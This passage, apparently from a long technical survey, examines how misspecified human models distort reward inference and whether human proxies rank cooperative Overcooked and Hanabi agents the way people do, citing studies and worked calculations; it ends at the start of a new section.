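In the random problems, when the robot had the correct model, seven of the eight irrational planners revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one did. This comparison used the best setting of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result shows only that a bias can help.

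The driving results show how a bias can help.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

A robot that spreads its belief evenly over four rewards has a loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead. That driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight on speed. The more short-sighted drivers also merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot. The losses fit this explanation. Narrowing four rewards to two gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If one reward produces distinctive behavior and the other three can't be told apart, the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824.

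Chan and colleagues also proved that an observer can sometimes infer a reward from Boltzmann-rational choices that they couldn't infer from perfectly rational ones. Suppose one option has a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of either 1 or 2. A perfectly rational person always takes the second option, so an observer can't tell which reward it has. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73% of the time if its reward is 1 and 88% of the time if its reward is 2, so an observer who knows β can tell which it is after enough choices.

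The robot's wrong assumption that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the biases themselves. In some cases, the robot would have done better to ignore the person and keep its starting beliefs, just as the coin-tossing assistant does better than the one that learned from the short-sighted chooser. In a similar example from the paper, set on the ice grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two goals and walks to it, and the robot concludes that the other goal can't be worth much more.

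A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid most of the harm. A robot that was given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one using the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when the person was short-sighted and its model had the wrong kind of short-sightedness. These results are encouraging for researchers who want to improve human models, but each simulated person had only one bias, and the robot had a formula for that bias or a similar one. Real people have a mixture of biases, and Chan and colleagues note that some are still unknown.

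### When a better model guarantees a better reward

No model of people will ever be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which small errors cannot do this.

They measured the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behavior. This is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to the probability the model gives it. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

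The negative result covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed human model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose inferred reward has a squared distance from the true reward of more than half the largest distance possible.

The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts, except for an attraction to the exact actions in the recordings. If the recordings include a steering angle of 12.381 degrees, this person is drawn to a tiny range around that angle. These ranges are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence, but they contain all the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's quirks would have to match the recordings.

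Their positive result limits the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the inferred reward, but only if two conditions hold. Only one reward can fit the person's behavior best, and both the real and the assumed behavior must be strongly log-concave in the reward, a condition whose strength the constant c measures. Roughly, the second condition means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze that breaks this rule. The best move is up when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4, is not up between 4 and 6, and is up again between 6 and 10.

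The short-sighted chooser doesn't meet the requirement for a unique reward. The far payoff doesn't affect what this person does, so their behavior fits every possible value of that payoff equally well.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence when the researcher has the wrong discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. Their test mazes have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's real discount factor were 0.97, the limit would be 500. The squared error in the inferred reward can't exceed 9 in these mazes anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing unless c is above about 110.

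The experiments were more reassuring than this calculation. They simulated players with various biases in three mazes and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some players were short-sighted, some had false beliefs about how the world works, and some were still learning. Smaller errors in the human model consistently went with smaller errors in the inferred reward.

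### Why Boltzmann survives some mistakes and not others

The Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of error than the older assumption that people always choose the best option. Suppose A is better than B, and someone chooses A 80% of the time. A researcher using the older assumption has to conclude that A and B are equally good, since the person chooses both, whereas one using the Boltzmann model correctly concludes that A is better.

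In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this for a researcher with unlimited data. They set two standards for an inferred reward. The looser one is that it has the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one is that it ranks all policies in the same order. If the researcher assumes that the person chooses perfectly, and the person departs from this at all, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to meet either standard.

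The Boltzmann model meets the looser standard whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. The short-sighted chooser doesn't meet these conditions, because they are most likely to take the worse action.

On the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and only if the person's β is the same for every choice.

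Inferred rewards are much more sensitive to mistakes about how the person plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the two standards with a distance between rewards. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the researcher has the discount factor even slightly wrong, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This applies to perfect choice, the Boltzmann model and almost any model with ordinary discounting.

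For example, a traveler can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Any reward for this trip can be turned into a second one by adding 990 for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 for continuing from there. If the traveler's discount factor is 0.99, the changes cancel out, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. The traveler then behaves identically under both rewards, so recordings of the traveler's behavior can't show which is the true one. But with a discount factor of 0.98, the changes make the stop worth 10 more, which may be enough to reverse the choice of route.

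A mistake about what the person expects to happen has a similar effect. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right might be equally likely to end up straight to the right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each result is worth the same to them as −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, because both average 1. On a dry floor, where every step goes as intended, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

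These are worst cases, and the traveler example needs enormous rewards that cancel out. A researcher who knows that no stop is worth 990 can rule out that example. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still allowed. The theorems show that a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, but they don't establish how large the error usually is.

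They also criticize how Hong and colleagues measured reward errors. Doubling every reward changes no decision but can produce a large squared distance, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite actions. They add that in most real cases more than one reward fits the behavior equally well. These are fair objections, but their own measure has a drawback too. If A has a reward of 100.01 and B has a reward of 100.00, someone with β = 1 picks A 50.25% of the time, and a slight error in the recorded frequency could reverse the inferred preference. Under their measure, this is a complete reversal, although choosing B loses only 0.01 of reward.

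### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the options available, so the researcher also has to know which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper buying peanuts. The store has a cheap, plain package and a more expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew the shopper had noticed only one package, the formula would give that purchase a probability of 1 under every possible reward, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

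To find out which mistakes do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava. They varied which routes the person could consider and which routes the robot assumed the person could consider. The table shows the average reward the robot lost because its assumption was wrong. A negative number means the wrong assumption increased the robot's reward.

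| Could the person consider the best route? | Routes on the robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's and others | 2.059 |

If the person could consider the best route, the wrong list made little difference on average. The worst results came when the person could not consider the best route and the robot's list also left out some routes that the person had rejected. The person's choice could then be the worst route on the robot's list. When someone appeared to choose a long route through lava over shorter, safer ones, the robot inferred that they liked long routes and lava. The average for this group comes largely from a few extreme cases, one of which lost 24.7. In every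 group, at least half the cases lost nothing.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume people choose from a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely. But this would not help the peanut buyer, because the robot's list is already too long. In another example, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. Including that one extra route reduced the robot's reward by 0.666.

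Researchers can avoid much of this problem by showing people two options and asking which is better. Developers of language models commonly do this, using the same Boltzmann formula to fit a reward to people's choices between two answers. They then know the list of options, but the other mistakes remain possible. A rater who reads only the opening of each answer is much like the short-sighted chooser, and may reliably prefer the answer that gets worse later on.

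### Evidence from real players

The rules of a computer game fix what earns points, which partly solves the problem of not knowing what real people want. Hong and colleagues used this in a further experiment with Lunar Lander, in which they recorded ten people playing and fitted a behavior clone to the combined recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-center. A method that assumes near-optimal flying could easily interpret such a crash as an attempt to land in the wrong place.

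The researchers then inferred the pad's location from the clone's flights. They started with a model of a near-optimal player and mixed in more and more of the clone's behavior. The error in the inferred location fell as the model came closer to the clone. They saw no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

This is better evidence than results based on a bias the researchers invented, because the mistakes came from real people. But the player whose reward they inferred was still a simulated human that averaged ten people together. The model also improved by moving directly toward the right answer. Researchers who study real people don't have that answer to mix in, and trying to correct one error in their model may introduce another.

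In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) tested whether the Boltzmann model could predict real people's next actions in three Overcooked kitchens, using games between pairs of people that Carroll and colleagues had recorded. The reward was known, so bad predictions could not come from a mistake about what the players were supposed to be doing. Neither the Boltzmann model nor a self-play agent predicted better than random guessing.

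They attribute the failure to the model's assumption that mistakes are independent of each other. In the Overcooked recordings, some players faced the same situation several times and made the same poor move each time. For the Boltzmann model to meet even the looser of Skalse and Abate's standards, the best action must be the most likely one, and in these situations it was not.

Laidlaw and Dragan kept the exponential formula but applied it to whole policies:

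P(policy) ∝ exp(β × the average total reward the policy earns).

In this model, a person picks a policy, probably a good one, and sticks to it. Each action gives more evidence about which policy they picked. The model needed the rules of the game but no human recordings in advance. By adapting to each player during a game of less than three minutes, it predicted their actions nearly as well as a behavior clone trained on other people's games.

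They also trained agents to cooperate with this simulated human. These agents scored higher than agents trained with a Boltzmann-rational partner, and nearly as high as those trained with a clone. However, the test partner was a human proxy, so these results do not show how well the agents would work with people.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward from behavior. That may be too strong, because predicting every step in a kitchen is harder than working out which of a few goals someone has, and Ziebart and colleagues used a similar model to predict most of the distance that taxi drivers covered. The result is still a serious warning because it comes from real people playing a simple game with an obvious aim.

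Their own model might do better at inferring rewards, since it would treat ten identical choices more like one habit than ten separate pieces of evidence. They left this for future work. Researchers could test it directly by giving each inference method an individual player's recordings from a game like Overcooked, without the scoring rules, and checking whether the inferred reward matched those rules.

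## Whether human proxies rank agents as people do, from 2021

A human proxy with inaccurate scores can still be useful if it ranks agents in the same order as people do. For example, if every agent earns 50 points less with the proxy than it would with people, a researcher who relies on the proxy still picks the right agent. Strouse and colleagues relied on the ranking when they used simulated scores to help decide which Overcooked agents people would play with. From 2021, several groups looked for reasons to doubt that proxies rank agents as people do. Some studied what average scores leave out and how cloned play differs from human play, and others compared the rankings directly.

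### Tests for awkward situations

Two agents with the same average score can fail in different situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a method from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for the inputs most likely to break a program. They had first tested their Overcooked agents with people, but the players varied so much that the researchers could learn little without a huge number of them. Even a large study would miss rare situations that are bound to come up once an agent has many users.

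They wrote ten kinds of test, each a situation in which a person can easily see what the agent should do. In one, the partner is carrying a soup and insists on delivering it, so the agent has to get out of the way. In another, the partner blocks the onion supply while a spare onion lies on a counter, and the agent should take the spare one. In a third, the partner has stopped playing, and the agent has to notice this and deliver the soup itself.

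Each test came in several versions with slightly different starting positions, because a trained agent may pass one version and fail another that a person would consider equivalent. Knott and colleagues compared the share of attempts each agent passed with its average score when playing with 20 simulated partners. Ten were behavior clones fitted to human games not used in training. The other ten were hand-written planners that chose a task such as fetching a dish, sometimes paused, and made mistakes with probabilities set by the Boltzmann formula.

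They then tried three ways to make agents more robust. The first started practice games from moments in recorded human games. The second replaced the clone with a planner as the practice partner, since a planner behaves sensibly even in situations missing from the recordings. The third used many practice partners instead of one.

| Change to the training | Effect on the situation tests | Effect on the average score |
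|---|---|---|
| Start from moments in human games | Better | None with cloned practice partners, worse with planners |
| One planner instead of one clone | Better in unusual situations, otherwise no better | Almost none |
| Many clones instead of one | Better | Better |
| Many planners instead of one | None or worse | None or worse |
| Half clones and half planners instead of all clones | Almost none | Much better |

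The situation tests support the human starting points and give no reason to prefer the mixed group of partners, whereas average scores alone would have favored rejecting the human starting points and adopting the mixed group. Knott and colleagues think the mixed group raised the average mainly because the test partners were also half clones and half planners. If so, there is no reason to expect the same gain with people.

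The situation tests have not been shown to predict success with people either. Knott and colleagues chose the situations themselves, partly by playing with trained agents and looking for weaknesses, and did not compare the results with games played with people. As a check, they ran the tests on a planner at its most capable settings. It passed 86% of the tests of unusual situations and 95% of the tests of awkward partners, while no trained agent passed more than 65% overall. The planner also passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, although it has almost no memory, so those tests don't quite measure memory.

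### Where cloned players differ from people

A human proxy's ranking would be easier to trust if the proxy played like a person. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, compared games played by the 2019 clones with the human recordings from that study. For each game, they calculated what share of the onions a player put into the pots and what share of the soups that player delivered, then plotted the results for Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the area covered by the human games.

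This is to be expected when a single model without memory is fitted to many people. Suppose half the players deliver every soup and the other half leave all the deliveries to their partners. A clone fitted to everyone will deliver about half the soups in every game. It has the right average but plays like neither group, so an agent tested with it never has to make all the deliveries itself.

Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, found that the player did nothing in 58% of the moves in the human recordings. They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react at every timestep. Clones fitted to these recordings stay in one place most of the time.

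Strouse and colleagues found that people also stand still a lot. But a person waiting for a soup or thinking about the next job moves once the wait is over. A clone without memory chooses from the same probabilities while the situation stays the same. If it gives "do nothing" a probability of 90%, it takes ten timesteps on average to choose anything else, whether or not there is a reason to wait.

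Researchers have dealt with stuck clones in different ways. Carroll and colleagues made the clone act randomly. The researchers who built a later agent, PECAN, kept that rule and also removed "do nothing" from the clone's options, as did Mahlau and colleagues. The resulting clone never chooses to wait, although the people it was trained to imitate did so more than half the time. Two papers can therefore both report scores "with the human proxy" when they used noticeably different partners. Mahlau and colleagues add that the game itself has changed between versions. In some, for example, a player can start cooking a soup before all the ingredients are in the pot, which makes the game much harder to learn.

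Their own agent estimates its partner's rationality during the game, on a scale similar to β in the Boltzmann model, and adjusts how much it relies on the partner accordingly. With the modified clone, it scored 37.6% more than PECAN on average across the five 2019 kitchens. This comparison used the clone instead of people, so the gain may reflect better cooperation in general or only with a partner who never waits.

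### The tomato soup

Researchers can use a clone only where they have recordings. The 2019 games involved only onion soup, so Yu and colleagues could not use the clones in two kitchens they designed with tomatoes. One of these kitchens, Distant Tomato, also shows a kind of human behavior that most simulated partners lack.

In this kitchen, onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but the tomatoes are farther away, so a pair scores more by making onion soup. A soup with both ingredients earns nothing. Yu and colleagues trained a Fictitious Co-Play agent here with practice partners that differed in skill but were all trying to earn the same reward, and all of them learned to make only onion soup. When the agent later played with someone who was filling a pot with tomatoes, it added onions and spoiled the soup.

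Yu and colleagues produced partners with other preferences by giving each one a private reward, which might include a bonus for picking up tomatoes or a penalty for delivering soup. They drew the bonuses and penalties at random, trained a partner on each combination, and kept the partners whose behavior differed most. They then trained their agent with these partners and with ordinary ones to earn as many points as possible with all of them. They called the method Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

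The new agent averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. The Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 16, and two other methods that train with varied partners scored 20 and 23. The script was not among the new agent's practice partners, but its behavior reflected the kind of strong preference that the method was designed for.

Twelve volunteers then played in this kitchen, and the difference in score disappeared. From one of the two starting positions, people trying to score as high as possible averaged 332 points with the new agent and 351 with Fictitious Co-Play. People, unlike the script, can see that their partner uses only onions and use only onions too.

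The agents still behaved differently with people. Only the new agent ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained some, averaging 1.41 times per game. It spoiled a tomato soup 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. The volunteers had also played freely with all four agents before the scored games and ranked them by helpfulness. They strongly preferred the new agent. Tests with the scripted partner therefore predicted well which agent people would find helpful, but were very poor at predicting the scores people would get.

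### Five training methods in two kitchens

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 145 people play one-minute games with seven agents in each of two kitchens, with the agents and kitchens in random order. They then compared how five of the training methods ranked by their results with people and with three kinds of simulated partner: a human proxy, a set of self-play agents, and partners of their own design.

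Three of the five methods were self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Maximum-entropy training resembles Fictitious Co-Play but also rewards the practice partners for behaving differently from one another. Cooperative open-ended learning keeps adding new partners as training goes on. These were the ranks in Counter Circuit:

| Test partner | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum-entropy training | Open-ended learning | Self-play | Correlation with people |
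|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Partners designed by Wang and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

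where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. For the human proxy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play is two places too low, maximum-entropy training is two places too high, and the other three are in the right place. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8. With five methods, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.60.

The proxy did better in Coordination Ring. It produced the same ranking as the partners designed by Wang and colleagues, which had a correlation of 0.90 with people's ranking and differed from it only in swapping second and third place. The self-play agents' ranking had a correlation of 0.70.

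Five methods are too few for these correlations to mean much on their own. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, and 21 of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.60 with the human ranking, so a random ranking has a 17.5% chance of matching people at least as well as the proxy did in Counter Circuit. The chance of reaching at least 0.90 is about 4%.

Self-play also makes every correlation look better, because it came last with people and with all three kinds of simulated partner in both kitchens. Researchers had known since 2019 that self-play agents were poor partners, so placing them last is an easy test. Ranking only the other four methods gives these correlations with people:

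| Test partner | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Partners designed by Wang and colleagues | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.40 | −0.80 |

Among the methods a researcher might seriously consider, the proxy's ranking in Counter Circuit bore little relation to the human ranking, and the self-play agents' ranking was nearly the reverse of the human one. Wang and colleagues found that groups of self-play agents learned similar behavior even when trained with different random seeds, settings and network designs. Testing an agent with a new group may therefore do little more than repeat its training.

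### How the best-performing test partners were made

The partners that matched the human ranking of agents perfectly in Counter Circuit came from a procedure much like Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Wang and colleagues drew random rewards for events such as picking up a dish or delivering a soup. For each reward, they trained a partner together with an agent that learned a best response to that partner. They discarded partners that could not deliver any soup even with that agent's help, which left up to 194 candidates.

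From these they chose partners for which an agent's best responses differed as much as possible. Two partners can behave differently and still need the same thing from an agent. One might fetch onions clockwise and the other counterclockwise, while both leave the deliveries to someone else. A test with many such partners would mostly measure whether an agent delivers soup. Wang and colleagues also added less skilled versions of the chosen partners, saved earlier in training.

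They also changed the scoring. For each partner, they divided the agent's score by the score of the best response, much as Carroll and colleagues had compared agents with a gold standard. This can change the ranking even when the games stay the same, because raw averages give more weight to partners with whom high scores are possible. Suppose the best possible score is 100 with one partner and 300 with another. Agent X scores 90 and 180, and agent Y scores 50 and 240. Y has the higher raw average, 145 to 135. But X averages 75% of the best possible score (90% and 60%), compared with 65% for Y (50% and 80%). When the test uses a single proxy, the division doesn't change the ranking, because every agent's score is divided by the same number.

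Wang and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because they proposed one of the three kinds of test partner. They also acknowledge that Hidden-Utility Self-Play builds its practice partners in a similar way to their test partners. This could give that method an advantage in their test, just as practice with a mixed group gave agents an advantage with the mixed test partners of Knott and colleagues. In Counter Circuit, the advantage would not have made the method's rank wrong, because people also ranked it first. In Coordination Ring, their test ranked it second and people ranked it third.

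A perfect match in one kitchen doesn't establish that the new partners resemble people, because they may merely favor a method that also happens to suit people there. A better check would include a strong method that builds its practice partners in a completely different way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write the list of events by hand, and that the list may not capture everything real partners want.

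The results from Wang and colleagues also show that the choice of kitchen matters as much as the choice of partner. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two of the original 2019 kitchens, the methods scored about the same, and even self-play did well, so no test partner can produce a meaningful ranking there. The scores differed more clearly when the team added several recipes or designed kitchens where the cooks had to exchange ingredients more often.

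### A second comparison in Counter Circuit

Yu and colleagues also compared the 2019 clones with 12 people as test partners in Counter Circuit. The table gives average scores from one of the two starting positions. Trajectory diversity is another method that trains its practice partners to differ from one another.

| Training method | With the clones | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 107 | 158 |
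| Maximum-entropy training | 109 | 137 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 96 | 128 |
| Trajectory diversity | 60 | 113 |

The first two methods scored about the same with the clones, while people scored about one soup more per game with Hidden-Utility Self-Play. The last method trailed maximum-entropy training by 49 points with the clones but only 24 with people. Overall scores with clones and with people are not comparable, because Yu and colleagues slowed the agents down for the human games by adding seven idle steps before each move. They did this because people had felt uncomfortable with faster partners and had little chance to contribute.

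In both studies, people did best with Hidden-Utility Self-Play in this kitchen, but the proxy did not rank it clearly ahead. The studies are not fully independent, since Wang and colleagues built their software on code from Yu and colleagues, but Wang's team trained new agents and recruited different people. Because the result was repeated, chance is a less likely explanation for the proxy's mistake.

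A probable cause is that Counter Circuit rewards passing onions over the middle counter. In the human games, the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent passed onions this way more often than any other agent. If the proxy rarely passes onions, an agent gains little from being good at it. With a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the middle counter, the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent scored 149, compared with 112 for the agent from maximum-entropy training, which supports this explanation. Counting how often the proxy passes onions would test it more directly.

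The two groups of people did not agree completely either. Yu and colleagues' volunteers scored higher with maximum-entropy training than with Fictitious Co-Play, while Wang and colleagues' participants did the reverse. In Coordination Ring, the four methods Yu and colleagues tested averaged between 185 and 193 points with people from the same starting position, so the order there may be largely chance. Since a second human study wouldn't match the first exactly, a fair target for a proxy would be the level of agreement between two groups of people who play with the same agents, which neither study measured.

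### Scores among programs and opinions of people

These comparisons use scores, but people also decide whether they want to keep working with a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* tested whether measurements made without people can predict what people think of their AI partners in Hanabi. The researchers had agents play 125 games with each partner from a collection of programs. Then 241 people each played four games with one of eight agents and four with another. After each set of games, they answered questions about trust, predictability and mutual understanding, and the researchers added up the answers for a teamwork rating.

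The test partners in this study were ordinary Hanabi programs. The researchers had also wanted to use programs that imitate people, but the developers of two such programs had not released them. The study therefore measures how well cross-play predicts human opinion, but not how well a human proxy would predict it.

One of the eight agents made random legal moves. The table shows the correlations with the teamwork rating, both including and excluding this agent.

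| Measurement | With the random agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of program | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Variety of its moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The random agent does badly with everyone, and people dislike it, so including it makes most measurements look informative. Including self-play has the same effect on the Overcooked rankings. Without the random agent, the correlation between people's ratings and agents' scores with other programs was no longer significant (p = .34). The two agents that scored highest with other programs, Other-Play and a related agent called Any-Play, got low ratings. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which teaches an agent to rely on what the rules of the game reveal instead of on private conventions,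 had lower scores with other programs but got some of the highest ratings.

These correlations are not comparable with the 0.60 from Counter Circuit, because they use individual ratings, two from each person, and people rate the same agent differently. If people disagreed enough, even a measurement that ranked the seven remaining agents perfectly would have a low correlation. The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the roughly 400 ratings concern only seven agents, and one unusual agent could change the result.

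People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. The correlation was 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in ratings. A researcher whose human proxy reproduced people's scores exactly would still have known little about how much a particular person liked an agent.

Some mistakes seem to particularly bother people. Participants could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable. The researchers also estimate that agents that discard a known playable card one percentage point more often get teamwork ratings 9 points lower, on a scale of 35. But apart from the random agent, no agent in the study made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Agents that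 make this mistake may also have other habits that people dislike.

People's opinions of agents may be no easier to reproduce than scores. Participants in the 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, but the two received similar teamwork ratings in this study. The 2021 participants compared the agents directly, which can reveal differences that separate ratings miss, while most participants in this study encountered at most one of the two.

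### Choosing which agents people should test

Proxies are cheaper than human participants and make tests easier to repeat. Wang and colleagues paid participants about 59 yuan each, or roughly 8,500 yuan in total, for 2,030 games that provided one comparison of seven agents in two kitchens. Repeating the comparison with different people would have cost as much again and might have produced a different ranking. A proxy can play thousands of games with every new version of an agent, and another laboratory can run the same proxy if the program hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues still regard people as the best test partners and offer their software as a supplement.

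These rankings suggest that a human proxy is a reasonable way to choose a shortlist of agents to test with people. In both kitchens, the three methods that did best with the proxy also did best with people. Choosing only the top method would have been less reliable. Maximum-entropy training came first with the proxy in both kitchens, but with people it came first in Coordination Ring and third in Counter Circuit. Self-play agents would have been a worse guide than the proxy, since Hidden-Utility Self-Play came fourth with them in both kitchens and a shortlist of three would have left it out.

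## Why the Overcooked gap arose: explanations tested from 2024 to 2026

In 2019, people scored higher in Overcooked with an agent trained with a model of human players than with agents trained by self-play. The model may have helped because it had human habits, or only because it was a more varied partner. It may also have led the agent into situations that self-play never reaches, such as a kitchen with plates left on three counters. From 2024 to 2026, researchers did more than before to vary the situations, partners and human data separately, and most tested their agents with people.

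### Situations missing from self-play

An agent can fail with a stranger even when the two have no conflicting conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. The button lights a numbered bulb, and the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. They don't need to agree on a code, because whether the number is odd or even always identifies the animal.

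Agents trained in self-play still failed with unfamiliar partners. Each Alice had learned to press only certain buttons, so her Bob had seen only a few of the bulbs light up and guessed badly when a new partner lit a different one. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner. Judged by cross-play scores alone, the failures would have looked like a clash of conventions, but Bob only lacked practice with the other bulbs.

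Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same problem in the five original kitchens. They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen. At ten points during training, they had every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth moment of those games. Each agent kept practicing with a copy of itself, but its games now started from the saved moments. The agents never practiced with each other, so they could not develop shared conventions through play. The total amount of practice stayed the same.

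| Kitchen | Self-play, with own copy | Self-play, with the other agents | Saved starts, with own copy | Saved starts, with the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The saved starts closed 87% of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination. But in Coordination Ring a gap of 71 points remained, and cooks who prefer opposite directions around the ring could easily lose that much.

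The saved moments also came from the same ten agents that each agent would later meet. The experiment is therefore good evidence of why those agents failed with each other, but weaker evidence about people, who create situations of their own. In Cramped Room, for example, agents from separate runs worked together almost perfectly, yet Carroll and colleagues had watched self-play agents in that kitchen keep trying to take one route while a person stood in the way. Cross-play can't reveal this problem if all self-play agents learn the same route.

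Gessler and colleagues saw something similar when they tested the 2019 agents in Cramped Room. After a human player put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Some of these agents had trained with a human model, so that training had not covered these situations either.

### Kitchens where the cooks need to communicate

Gessler and colleagues argue that the original kitchens are a weak test of coordination because both cooks can see everything. Each can work out a good joint plan from the current situation, and they fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. Most of the kitchens also have few good plans to choose from.

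In OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, each cook sees only the nearby squares, and the game picks a random recipe that may be visible to only one of them. In the "grounded" kitchens, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe but costs points. The "protocol" kitchens have no button, but a signal shows when a delivery was correct, so the pair could work out a code as they play. In the "demonstration" kitchens, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other one uses.

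The table shows the simpler kitchen of each type. The first number is the agent's score with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with agents from other runs. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

| Training method | Grounded | Protocol | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with saved starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
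| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Starting training episodes from saved game states helped a lot in the demonstration kitchen, but in the other two kitchens agents still scored below zero with partners from other training runs. Self-play agents had developed private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that agents from other runs had not learned. Fictitious Co-Play did better with unfamiliar partners in those two kitchens, but it scored poorly even with a copy of itself. Gessler and colleagues think a larger population of practice partners might have helped it.

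No people played in these kitchens, so it is unknown whether success there predicts success with people. Whether the old kitchens are a weak test also depends on what researchers want to measure, because an agent that freezes when someone leaves a plate in an odd place is a bad partner even if the failure has nothing to do with conventions.

### One agent, many kitchens

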